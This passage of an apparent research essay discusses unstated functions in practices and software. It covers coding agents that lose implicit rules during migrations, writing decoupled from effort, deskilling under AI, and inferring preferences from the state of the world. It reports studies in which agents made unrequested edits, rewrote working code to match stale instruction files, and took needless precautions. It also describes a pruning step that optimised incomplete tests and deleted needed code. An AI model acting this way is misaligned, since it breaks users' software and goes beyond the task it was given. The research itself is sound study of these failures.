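The agent failed on 100 of the 331 instructions. In 94 of those cases it left something out, and in the other six the implementation was faulty. The largest group contained 42 instructions, most of which belonged to neighbouring functions such as data imports, reports and email notifications. The 12 migrations took 59 minutes and cost about 50 dollars in total, so a company might be tempted to accept them without much checking.

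One omitted rule concerned consumption codes, which identify types of use such as water or energy. The old program refused to delete certain codes. Some were system defaults, and another was loaded from the database into a variable each time the program started. Someone reading the source could see that the program compared a code with this variable before deleting it, but not which code the variable held. The new version dropped the check, so a user could delete a code that the old program protected.

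The agent also omitted a filter that kept invalid records out of the list of brands. The filter only checked that the record's number was greater than zero, and it was in the code for a screen instead of the main code for brands. The agent omitted an option that hid energy from a list of consumption types, too.

The most consequential example involved purchase requests. When a client had switched on approval levels, the old program saved the request, emailed the people who had to approve it, and left it pending until they did. The new version saved every request as open and emailed nobody. Someone testing it would see that requests were saved and might not notice that the approval step was missing.

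A rule's location in the code seemed to matter as much as the size of the feature. The agent kept 92 percent of the rules for negotiating proposals, a 4,158-line feature whose rules were grouped in well-organised classes. It kept only 67 percent of the rules for managing brands, a 926-line feature. Alves and colleagues conclude that the agent handled explicit rules well but overlooked those in optional parameters, settings that change and the code behind screens.

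A second engineer independently judged the 160 rules and agreed with the first on 149 of them, so the scores do not depend much on one person's opinion. But there were only two complex features, both from the same system. The catalogue also includes only the rules noticed by the engineer who compiled it, so losing a rule that the engineer missed would not have lowered the score.

The 47 percent figure is therefore a rough estimate for one agent working without feedback, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. An engineer with the list of 100 failures could probably have had the agent fix many of them, but most companies have no such list when they start a migration.

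### Finding a rule and keeping it are separate abilities

Ahmed and Galib measured the two abilities separately. They wrote eight small programs in the style of old telecom and banking software, with 106 rules in total, 42 of them implicit. One program, for example, blocked orders from suspended accounts but let through orders to disconnect the service.

AgentModernize divides the work among four agents. The first lists the program's rules. The second turns the list into a graph of operations, with the conditions that must hold before and after each one. The third writes a Python program from the graph, and the fourth tests it and sends failures back for correction, up to three times. Separate tests, one for each rule covered, then checked whether the finished program followed the original rules. The main results used GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model.

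| Program | Rules | Rules found | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order validation | 12 | 12 | 50.0% |
| Billing disputes | 12 | 10 | 12.1% |
| Service activation | 14 | 13 | 0% |
| Circuit inventory | 13 | 12 | 25.0% |
| Fault escalation | 13 | 10 | 0% |
| Contract renewal | 12 | 12 | 53.3% |
| Account migration | 15 | 14 | 43.6% |
| Bank transactions | 15 | 15 | 0% |

On average, AgentModernize found 92.3 percent of the rules, but its programs passed only 23.0 percent of the tests. Ahmed and Galib do not report how many implicit rules it found, but it missed only eight rules in total, so it found at least 34 of the 42 implicit ones, or 81 percent.

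Even when an agent finds a rule, the new program may not enforce it. In the service activation program, the new code contained the individual checks but did not connect them into a working sequence. Similarly, in the Visual Basic migration, the agent wrote a check that no two mobile devices had the same serial number, but the code for adding and updating devices never called it. The first reviewer counted the rule as lost, while the second counted it as kept because the check was in the code, even though it had no effect.

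Later corrections can also break rules that the agent had already kept. In the billing program, the version without feedback passed 75.8 percent of its tests. The feedback step fixed two rules but broke seven others, and the score fell to 12.1 percent. For contract renewal, however, feedback raised the score from zero to 53.3 percent.

Even if an agent kept each rule with 95 percent probability, independently of the others, it would keep all 33 rules of the purchase-request feature only about 18 percent of the time.

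A mechanical translator that converts a program line by line can preserve even a check that nobody has noticed, much as cooks who copy every step of preparing cassava are protected by steps they cannot explain. But the translation will also preserve old bugs and be awkward to maintain. An agent that rewrites the program more cleanly has to recognise what each odd-looking line does, or it may remove the check.

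The gap between 92.3 and 23.0 percent is probably too large, because the first figure may be too high and the second too low. One annotator wrote the programs and the list of rules, with GPT-4o suggesting candidates, so the list may favour rules that language models find easily. The programs had only 195 to 310 lines, which is tiny for business software. Some of the generated outputs could not run, because the model had written prose instead of code or because software versions were incompatible. A program that does not start fails the test for every rule, including rules that it contains.

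The results with stronger models were no more encouraging, although the same problems affect these results. With GPT-5.3-codex, a model specialised in programming, AgentModernize passed 7.8 percent of the tests, while a single prompt to the same model passed 16.0 percent. The single prompt passed every test for fault escalation, so the model could sometimes preserve a whole set of rules, but not reliably.

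### Changes that nobody needed

Agents can also lose rules by changing code they should have left alone. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* with a benchmark called FixedBench. They took 200 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, applied the correct fix for each, and then gave the agent the original report. The right response was to leave the program's code unchanged, although agents could add tests or documentation. Across five models, agents made undesirable changes in 35 to 65 percent of cases.

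The wording of the instructions made a large difference. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

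Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified that the bug was already fixed at similar rates under the last two instructions, 79.5 and 81.0 percent. It was much more likely to then leave the code alone when the instruction made clear that doing nothing was acceptable. But this permission also made both models more likely to leave the code alone when an earlier fix was incomplete and more work was needed. On 150 such tasks, Sonnet 4.6 made this mistake 81.3 percent of the time with the permission, up from 70.7 percent without it.

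FixedBench counts unnecessary changes but doesn't measure the damage they do, so we can't tell how many broke a rule. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gives a clearer example of damage, in which a project's written instructions for agents were out of date and contradicted its code. In 20 of 80 runs, OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote the working code to match the instructions, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence stopped the rewriting entirely. Anthropic's Claude Code never rewrote existing code, with or without the sentence.

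Studies from late 2026 suggest that newer models still do unrequested work, though the studies measure it differently and so can't show a trend. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models tasks that included evidence that a particular precaution, such as a backup or an extra check, was unnecessary. The models took such precautions anyway in 11.2 to 58.7 percent of runs. Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate even though it completed 95.8 percent of its tasks, so skill at a task does not guarantee restraint. However, an unneeded backup is less likely to break an old rule than an unneeded rewrite.

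*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra. The researchers took 6,728 successful solutions to bug reports, undid each separate piece of the change, and reran the tests. On average, the tests still passed without 11 percent of the pieces of program code, and 89 percent of those pieces changed what the program did. By this measure, though, 11 of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the human developers who had fixed the same bugs. The agents also did better than the developers on average, but they did worse when the researchers also compared the programs' behaviour.

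The tests alone classified 33 percent of the developers' pieces of code as unneeded, but comparing behaviour reduced this to 3 percent. Nearly a third of the pieces therefore did something that no test checked.

Goel and colleagues then tried removing every piece of an agent's code that the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests did not require. This removed about two thirds of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed. Most of the wrongly removed pieces did things that none of those tests exercised. The procedure optimized an incomplete objective, and it deleted unstated functions because removing them did not lower the score, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts. But the code came from bug fixes in open-source projects, not migrations of old business systems, so we can't infer from these results how many implicit rules GPT-6 Astra would have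 kept in the shopping-mall software.

### What an agent cannot learn from the code

A program's behaviour depends partly on things outside its source code. DoorDash, an American delivery company, has more than 56,000 feature flags, which are settings that switch parts of its software on or off. Once a feature is permanently on, someone should remove its flag and keep only the code in use. Chandratre and Datar (2026), in *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, point out that the default written in the code may differ from the value in the live system. An agent that read only the code could make the wrong behaviour permanent.

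DoorDash's agent therefore looks up the live value, and an engineer confirms it before the agent edits anything. Of 50 removals, 45 were usable, some after a small revision. The other five were incomplete, and the company found no new bugs in any of the 50. The task is narrower than a migration, but the results show that an agent can do well when it can look up the missing fact and a person checks it.

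Keeping every old setting would not be safe either. Chandratre and Datar mention a trading firm that reused an old flag during an update and set off 460 million dollars of unintended trades in 45 minutes. A team that finds an implicit rule usually needs to know the reason for it before deciding whether to keep it.

The block on deleting consumption codes could exist for any of several reasons. Other parts of the system might still refer to those codes. An auditor might require the mall to keep old meter readings traceable. Or the block might have prevented a crash in another program that the company retired years ago, in which case nobody needs it now. The code for the block would look the same in all three cases. An agent could investigate the first by searching the rest of the system, but for the other two it would probably have to ask the mall's accountants or someone who remembers the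 retired program.

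## Which functions depend on people doing the work themselves?

Programmers who replace old software can check the new version by comparing its outputs with the old version's. For some practices, this check would miss a loss even if it covered every output, because part of the value comes from a person having done the work. In 2022, people who had paid $599 for "hand-signed" copies of a Bob Dylan book compared photographs online and found that their signatures were identical. Dylan had used an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature from a template. The publisher offered refunds even though the signatures looked right.

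*Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour, 2026) argues that AI spreads this problem to almost anything people write. A language model can produce an email, an essay or a legal opinion without anyone doing the thinking that writing one used to require. Comparing only the texts misses whatever that thinking contributed.

### Three roles of the process of writing

Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour distinguish three reasons to care how a text came about. The process can give readers evidence of things they can't observe directly, such as the writer's knowledge or interest. It can help the writer develop a skill or form a judgment. It can also be part of what gives the text its status, so the same words would count as something else if they were produced differently. One text can serve all three functions.

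| Role of the process | Student essay | Judge's written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the writer | Shows what the student knows | Show that the judge considered both sides' arguments |
| Formation of skill or judgment | Teaches the student to build an argument | Make the judge deliberate more carefully |
| Part of the text's status | Makes the essay the student's own achievement | Count as a ruling because an authorised judge issued them |

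Suppose a student hands in a chatbot's essay that is as good as the one the student would have written. The teacher can't infer from it what the student knows. The student has missed the chance to discover, while writing, that an argument doesn't work. The essay is also not the student's achievement, at least on the philosopher Gwen Bradford's account, in which an achievement consists of a difficult process and its product.

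Suppose a judge decides a case and has a model draft the reasons, which match word for word what the judge would have written. The parties can't tell from the text whether the judge weighed their arguments. The judge also loses a check on the decision, since people who try to write out their reasons sometimes find that the reasons don't hold up. But if the judge adopts the draft and issues it through the proper procedure, it may still be a valid ruling, even though it no longer serves those other two functions.

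Claims about evidence and formation are causal, so researchers can test them. If a student submits a chatbot's essay, the student may do worse in a later exam and the teacher may recommend the wrong student for a scholarship, even if the essay is identical to the one the student would have written. A loss of status need not have any observable effect. A Dylan fan who never learned that an autopen had signed the book would have enjoyed it just as much. Merton defined a function as an observed consequence, which fits evidence and formation better than status.

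For many texts, only the quality of the text matters. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour measure losses against how people wrote before generative AI, but they accept that institutions may reasonably change what they want from a text. They ask anyone who claims a loss to explain why the old activity still matters now that a machine can replace it. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Suits, someone who goes up a mountain with ropes has still climbed it, but someone who arrives by helicopter has not. Whether a given kind of AI help resembles the ropes or the helicopter depends on the purpose of the activity. For example, a spelling checker does little harm to a history essay but defeats the purpose of a spelling test.

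### How a shortcut exposes a disagreement

People can share a practice for years without agreeing on what it is for. American courts, for example, expect government agencies to give detailed reasons for new regulations. Some people think this requirement is useful because writing the reasons makes officials deliberate. Others think it is useful because a thorough record takes a lot of work, so an agency's willingness to produce one shows the court how much the agency values the policy. Both groups can defend the same rule as long as officials have to write the record themselves.

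If a model can write an equally thorough record in an afternoon, the record no longer guarantees deliberation or shows commitment. A court that wants to repair the rule then has to decide which of the two it wanted. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour distinguish first-order decoupling, in which a text becomes available without the work that used to produce it, from second-order decoupling, in which the functions that this work served together become separate. The court faces the second kind, where people who relied on the same text for different reasons can no longer avoid their disagreement.

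In 2011, while abroad, President Barack Obama authorised an autopen to sign legislation. A machine can provide the signature if it is only evidence that the president has approved the bill, but not if signing by hand is part of the procedure that turns a bill into law. The White House relied on a 2005 Justice Department opinion, which concluded that a president may delegate the act of signing but not the decision to sign. This distinction had made no practical difference when presidents signed in person, because they did both at the same time.

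In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, invited public comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, and received millions of automated ones. If the purpose of public comments is to supply information and arguments, automated comments are mainly a nuisance to sort. But if a comment also shows that a citizen cared enough to write, a script that submits comments in citizens' names destroys that evidence.

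Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour find a parallel in the mathematician Terence Tao's account of mathematics. Its goals used to advance together, so mathematicians could pursue one or two and leave the rest mostly implicit. Tao writes that under excessive optimization the goals "diverge from one another". For example, somebody who proved a difficult theorem usually came to understand it, so counting theorems was a tolerable way to track understanding. That is no longer true if a machine can produce the proof. Similarly, in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the proxy and the person's real utility rise together at first and then separate. Some functions may therefore be unstated because nobody had a reason to distinguish them from the official goal.

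### Job applications as evidence

The economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling explains how effort can be informative even when its product is worth little. Suppose writing a tailored application takes effort worth $2 to a suitable freelancer and $6 to an unsuitable one, and raises either one's expected earnings by $4. Only the suitable freelancers will write one, so an employer can pick them out. If AI reduces the effort to almost nothing, everyone will send one. All the applications will look better, but the employer will no longer be able to tell from the tailoring who is suitable.

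In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where freelancers apply for jobs with a price and a short proposal. Their data covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal responded to the job post, and click records to estimate how long the freelancer had spent on the proposal.

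Before ChatGPT, freelancers wrote more tailored proposals when they spent more time on them. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised the chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by about $26. By the spring and summer of 2024, that figure had fallen to about $15, even though the average proposal had become more tailored. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less time. Tailoring also no longer predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job successfully.

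Other changes could explain part of this decline. The average number of applications per job more than doubled, from 29 to 63, so employers may have read each one less carefully. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert used a model of the pre-ChatGPT market to simulate hiring if proposals revealed nothing about ability. They predicted that employers would hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

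*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) used 5.8 million applications to study the launch of the platform's AI tool in April 2023. By an obvious measure the tool succeeded, since access to it increased the similarity between freelancers' letters and the job posts by 19 percent. But the link between this similarity and callbacks, in which an employer contacts an applicant for a private chat, weakened by 52 percent. The drop began in the first month, so a gradual change in the kinds of jobs is an unlikely explanation. However, GPT-4, which OpenAI had released only a month before the tool, may have contributed.

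The link also weakened by 36 percent for letters that freelancers wrote without the platform's tool. Some of those freelancers may have used ChatGPT instead, but the result suggests that people who still wrote their own letters benefited less from doing so. The availability of AI can make a text less convincing even if the writer never used AI.

Employers seem to have found a functional alternative in freelancers' reputation scores, which summarise their past work. The link between these scores and callbacks became 22 percent stronger. Cui and colleagues found no visible change in wages or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or completed work. This is evidence that losing the signal does not have to damage the whole market.

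The result covers only five months, though, and freelancers used the tool for about 17 percent of letters. Completion rates also can't show whether employers passed over a better applicant. Newcomers have no reputation score to replace the lost signal, so employers could hire fewer of them even if the total number of hires stayed the same. The null result therefore doesn't rule out the change in who gets hired that Galdin and Silbert simulated, although their simulation also predicted a 5 percent fall in wages.

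The effect may depend on which part of a letter influences employers. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved weaker applicants' letters but did not get those applicants more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters.

### Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

Colonoscopy provides some of the best data on whether people lose a skill when software does part of their work. A doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The manifest function of searching without AI is to find growths in the current patient, but the search may also keep the doctor in practice for later patients.

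*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards, a drop with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

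Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and searched less attentively without it. But Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and their patients may have been different. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

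Randomised trials have found that AI software raises detection by about 8 percentage points on average, yet the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations with it. That is below their rate before they had any AI, although the difference could be due to chance. Patients or workload may therefore explain some of the drop, unless the doctors had become less attentive even with the software's help. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

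Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their detection rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
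|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. For the experienced doctors, the estimate is precise enough to make a lasting drop as large as the Polish one unlikely. The result is less reassuring for the inexperienced doctors, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. By then the group had also been in the study for almost two years on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Learning could also have hidden a loss in a three-year study that the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a reassuring signal.

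The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegians no longer had it at all, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after the software is removed. Even a temporary loss would matter to a hospital whose AI system failed. But the evidence for a temporary loss comes mainly from one study with a serious rival explanation, and there is little evidence so far for a permanent loss.

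### Entry-level work as training

The Polish doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies before they used AI. People who start their careers after AI has taken over the routine work may never acquire the skill in the first place. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Their argument has four steps:

1. People become experts partly by doing routine work.
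2. AI makes it cheaper for firms to automate that work than to give it to juniors.
3. Fewer juniors gain the experience that would make them experts.
4. Years later, there are too few people who can check what the AI systems produce, just as there is more to check.

A firm's accounts may list only the spreadsheets a junior analyst produces, but the job also trains the analyst to become a senior one. No single firm has a strong reason to pay for that training, because the analyst may leave for a competitor.

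Catalini and colleagues also describe a possible functional alternative to routine work. AI could generate realistic practice cases that help people master a field faster. Junior jobs include much tedious work that teaches nothing, so well-designed practice might be an improvement. It is still unclear whether practice would teach the same judgment as work with real clients and consequences.

In some jobs, the same work serves as both training and evidence of ability. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) models the market for research assistants who hope to enter a doctoral programme. These assistants accept low pay partly because a professor who has seen their work can write them a convincing recommendation. If an assistant can use AI to get polished results with little thought, the professor can no longer judge effort or ability from the results. Wang calls this "effort laundering".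 The model doesn't imply that every assistant loses, because professors who want a few excellent papers have reason to use AI to support assistants' creative work, while those who want many papers have reason to automate.

Both works are theoretical, so they show how the loss could happen but not that it is happening. A fall in junior hiring would not confirm it, since firms also hire fewer juniors when business is bad. Researchers would need to compare people who did the routine work with similar people who skipped it, and see several years later which group was better at catching mistakes.

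### Who notices each loss, and what gets repaired

Employers reacted within a month of losing this evidence, because they still had to choose someone and the letters no longer helped. Cui and colleagues found that the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51 percent among employers who had hired on the platform before the tool's launch, compared with 28.5 percent among those who had not. Knowing how applications used to look may have helped the first group notice the change.

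Lost training is much harder to notice. Students and junior employees don't know what they would have learned, and meanwhile their work may look better than ever. Rohde (2026) argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that good AI output can convince managers that a firm still has abilities it is losing. The argument is conceptual and has no new data, but the problem is real for anyone who monitors only the output. The Polish researchers could detect a change because they had records of examinations from before the software arrived.

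People may discover a loss of status only by accident. Dylan's buyers found out about the autopen by comparing photographs. In 2023, students at Vanderbilt University were upset when a condolence email about a mass shooting included a note that ChatGPT had helped write it. Writers can also lose something that readers would not notice was gone. If an agency used a model to predict exactly what a citizen would have said, officials would get the same information, but the citizen would not have taken part.

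Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour expect institutions to restore the lost evidence first, because teachers, editors and employers notice the loss immediately and can often change the rules. An oral exam can show a teacher what a student understands without giving the student practice in constructing and revising a written argument. A chatbot that asks probing questions might help the student learn, but it can't show what the student can do alone. Supervised writing without AI could restore some of the evidence and some of the practice, though it takes up class time and leaves little room for long research or many drafts.

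One proposal would award mathematics doctorates for expertise that students demonstrate in a rigorous defence, even if AI produced their results. Students would still train under a supervisor, and examiners would still have evidence of their understanding, but students would no longer have to discover the results themselves.

Keeping some of the work manual may not be enough to preserve a skill. In Poland, doctors worked without AI in 648 of the 1,382 examinations done after its introduction. If the fall in detection came from a loss of skill, doing nearly half the work unaided did not prevent it.

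An institution may also stop looking for a fix and decide that it only ever needed the text. Hospitals are adopting AI scribes that write up a doctor's notes. A faster and more complete note is a better record, but writing the note also gives a trainee an occasion to pull together scattered information and commit to an assessment. A journal that can't tell how much of a paper its authors wrote may likewise decide to judge only the paper's contribution. That might be sensible, but the difficulty of checking whether authors did the work is not evidence that the work had no function.

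## Can an AI system infer unstated functions from the way the world is already arranged?

If a fragile vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been taking care to walk around it, which suggests that they want it intact. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into a method for inferring unstated preferences. People easily leave such preferences out of their instructions because the world already satisfies them.

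The method works in small simulated rooms. It is much less suited to finding latent functions, because it recovers what people wanted and acted to preserve, and by definition nobody wanted a latent function.

### From an intact vase to a reward

Shah and colleagues suppose that a person, Alice, has been acting in a room for some time before a robot arrives. The robot sees only the room's present state, s₀. It then reasons as follows:

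1. A list of features, f(s), describes any state s of the room, for example by the number of broken vases. Alice's reward is a weighted sum of these features, r(s) = θ · f(s), but the robot does not know the weights θ.
2. Alice tends to choose well but sometimes errs. The probability that she takes an action is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is roughly the total reward she can expect after taking it. She chooses almost at random between options of similar value and nearly always takes an option that is much better than the rest.
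3. For any given weights, the robot can calculate the probability of a whole past, τ, by multiplying the probabilities of Alice's actions and of their results.
4. The robot did not see the past, so it adds up the probabilities of every past that ends in the present state: p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ).
5. It looks for the weights that make this sum large, with a mild preference for small weights.
6. It adds the weights it has inferred to those in its instructions: θ_final = θ_Alice + λ θ_stated. The number λ determines how much the instructions count.

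Broken vases get a negative weight in step 5 because an indifferent Alice would have broken the vase in many of the possible pasts.

### A carpet that nobody has walked on

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give the example of an untrodden carpet in a place where people can reach a goal by crossing it or by taking a paved path. To put numbers on this, suppose the two routes are equally long for Alice, and the robot initially considers it equally likely that she doesn't care about the carpet or that each walk across it lowers her reward by 2 units. If she doesn't care, she takes the path with probability 0.5. If she minds, the probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 0.88.

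| Trips Alice has made | Chance of an untrodden carpet if she doesn't care | Chance if she minds | Probability that she minds, given an untrodden carpet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 64% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 94% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.28 | 99.7% |

If the carpet is untrodden, Alice must have taken the path every time. If she has made two trips and the carpet has one set of footprints, there are two possible pasts, because she could have crossed it on either trip. The robot adds the probabilities of these two pasts, which gives 0.50 if she doesn't care and 0.21 if she minds. The probability that she minds then falls to 30 percent.

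Suppose the robot accepts the weight of −2. From where it starts, crossing the carpet would save time worth 1 unit under its instructions. With λ = 1, crossing scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the robot takes the path. With λ = 3, crossing scores 3 − 2 = 1, so it crosses. The robot can't determine the right λ from the state of the carpet, and Shah and colleagues tuned it in their experiments.

The inference also depends heavily on how many trips the robot believes Alice has made. If she has never needed to cross the room, or if somebody laid the carpet this morning, the untrodden carpet is no evidence of what she wants.

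### Tests in small simulated rooms

Shah and colleagues tested the method in simulated grids where the instructions left out something Alice cared about. They compared a robot using the method with one that followed only the instructions, one that also avoided changing any feature of the room, and one that avoided making states of the room unreachable.

| Test | Instructions only | Avoid any change | Avoid losing reachable states | Infer from the room |
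|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door without breaking a vase on the way | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Same, with a moving toy train that can also break | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Harvest apples, after seeing two in a basket and getting no instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Use a battery to keep the train running, when the instructions mention the train | Passes | Passes only with a small penalty | Passes only with a small penalty | Passes |
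| Same, when the instructions omit the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Avoid a vase that was never near Alice's route | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The train and battery tests show the advantage of inferring preferences rather than avoiding change. The robot that avoided any change immediately broke the train to keep it in the same place. In the battery tests, Alice had already used one of two batteries, so a robot that inferred preferences could tell that using another was acceptable.

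The method failed with the distant vase because Alice would not have broken it whether or not she cared about it. The method passed this test when her starting position was treated as uncertain, because the inference then included pasts in which the vase was in her way.

The robot made false inferences even in the successful runs. In the vase room, it gave carpets a small positive weight because Alice's likely routes crossed them. In the battery test, it concluded that Alice wanted the train to run and also that she didn't want batteries, since either preference would explain why a battery was gone. These mistakes did no harm in the tests, but a robot with a different task might throw away the remaining battery.

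If the robot assumed that Alice had been active for longer than she had, it still learned what to avoid, but it was worse at learning what to do. For example, if it assumed that she had picked only two apples in 100 steps, it would infer that she didn't want apples very much.

The grids also made the problem easier than it would be in a real house. The robot had an exact model of how the room worked, and the researchers had written the list of features that might matter, which already included broken vases. The robot only had to infer how much each one mattered.

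### Larger settings and later work

Adding up every possible past is feasible only in a tiny world. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) instead trains neural networks to simulate backwards from the present state. One network predicts the action that led to a state, and another predicts the state before that action. The method then simulates forwards from the reconstructed past, using its current estimate of the reward. If a feature appears more in the backward simulations than in the forward ones, the method raises its weight in the reward estimate. The method also learns the features from data, so nobody has to list them.

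Lindner and colleagues tested this on simulated bodies that learn to move. From a single snapshot of a two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg, the method learned to balance fairly well, though the cheetah sometimes fell over. Results on standard tasks were uneven. The table gives average scores for methods given ten snapshots of an expert.

| Task | Expert | Simulate the past | Stay close to the average snapshot |
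|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 335 | 3 |
| Run forwards | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 |
| Run backwards | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 |

Simply staying close to the snapshots worked much better for running backwards but was useless for balancing a pendulum. A snapshot of a running body already includes its speed, so there is little left to infer from its past. The backward networks were also hard to train and their errors accumulated, so Lindner and colleagues simulated at most ten steps when learning the balancing skill, whereas a social practice can have centuries of history.

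Both methods are now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have extended the idea in several directions. Jeon and colleagues treated the present state as one of many implicit choices that reveal what people want, alongside switching a robot off or pushing its arm away. Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, examined the internal activations of an agent that lost reward whenever a simulated human got angry and took back apples. The activations predicted the human's satisfaction better than the raw image of the scene did, scoring 0.93 against the image's 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. When the human's anger no longer reduced the agent's reward, the activations scored only 0.79. The agent had learned about the preference because ignoring it led to a loss of reward.

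Household robotics now uses language models for the same purpose. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) describes a model that predicts, from a partly arranged room, where its owner would want the remaining objects. The evaluation included rankings by 108 online raters. The model's remaining errors came partly from misjudging the room's layout and what its surfaces were for. In *OMAR* (Kreis, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a robot infers how somebody has organised a shelf and places an unfamiliar object accordingly. These systems draw on a language model's general knowledge of households, so they don't need to simulate how the room came to be arranged that way.

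A shelf is a favourable case for inferring functions because its owner put things there on purpose. The reasons can still be hard to tell apart, since a cup beside the kettle could be there for any of the four that *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) names: practical use of space, habitual convenience, keeping similar things together, and common sense.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested something closer to unstated functions. It gave AI agents simple requests in simulated settings where they could discover an unstated requirement, such as a privacy limit, by looking around. In February 2026, the best of 16 models passed 48.3 percent of the 205 scenarios, and developers have released stronger models since. The scenarios contain only requirements that their designers thought of, so they can't show how well an agent would find one that nobody had noticed.

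### Applying the method to a rain ceremony

Suppose an AI system applies Shah and colleagues' reasoning to the Hopi rain ceremony and infers what people want from the long distances they travel to attend. If its list of features includes only rain and working hours, it can't give any weight to the group's unity. Whoever adds unity to the list must already suspect that it matters.

Adding it creates another problem. The method assumes that Alice knows what her actions lead to, so a wish for unity would explain attendance, but so would a wish for rain, for the ceremony itself or for a few days away from the fields. The battery test has the same ambiguity on a small scale. If the system inferred a wish for unity, it would be right that unity matters but wrong about why people came. The same reasoning could equally have led it to a by-product that benefits nobody.

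The system might still protect the function by accident. If it concluded that people value the ceremony for its own sake, it would leave the ceremony alone, and the group would go on meeting. But that conclusion wouldn't help someone who has decided to replace the ceremony and needs to know what the replacement must supply, because it would give the system no reason to suggest a seasonal market.

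Shah and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. Their method would not infer that people want the air to contain oxygen, because the air contains oxygen in spite of what people do. A latent function is a little easier to infer, because people do keep up the practice that produces it, though not for that reason.

The method is better suited to functions that people know and act on but have not written down. The British doctors who kept updating paper cards after their practices bought computers are an example. A system that noticed the fresh handwriting could infer that the cards gave the doctors something the computer didn't, and could then ask them what it was.

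Lindner and colleagues point out two further difficulties, both worse in a society than in a house. A room may be messy because its owner is too busy to clean it, so its state doesn't always show what the owner wants. Their model also assumes a single person, whereas a real environment results from many people acting at once, each constrained by the others. An expressway through a poor neighbourhood shows what the planners were able to impose on its residents. A system that treated the whole city as one person would conclude that everyone in it, including those residents, wanted the expressway there.

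### Replacing choice with selection

One possible repair is to assume that the arrangement survived selection, rather than that people chose it. The calculation can keep the same form, with a practice's probability of lasting another generation replacing Alice's probability of choosing an action. The aim is then to find which properties of the practice would make its survival likely. This removes the obstacle for latent functions, because nobody has to have intended or recognised them.

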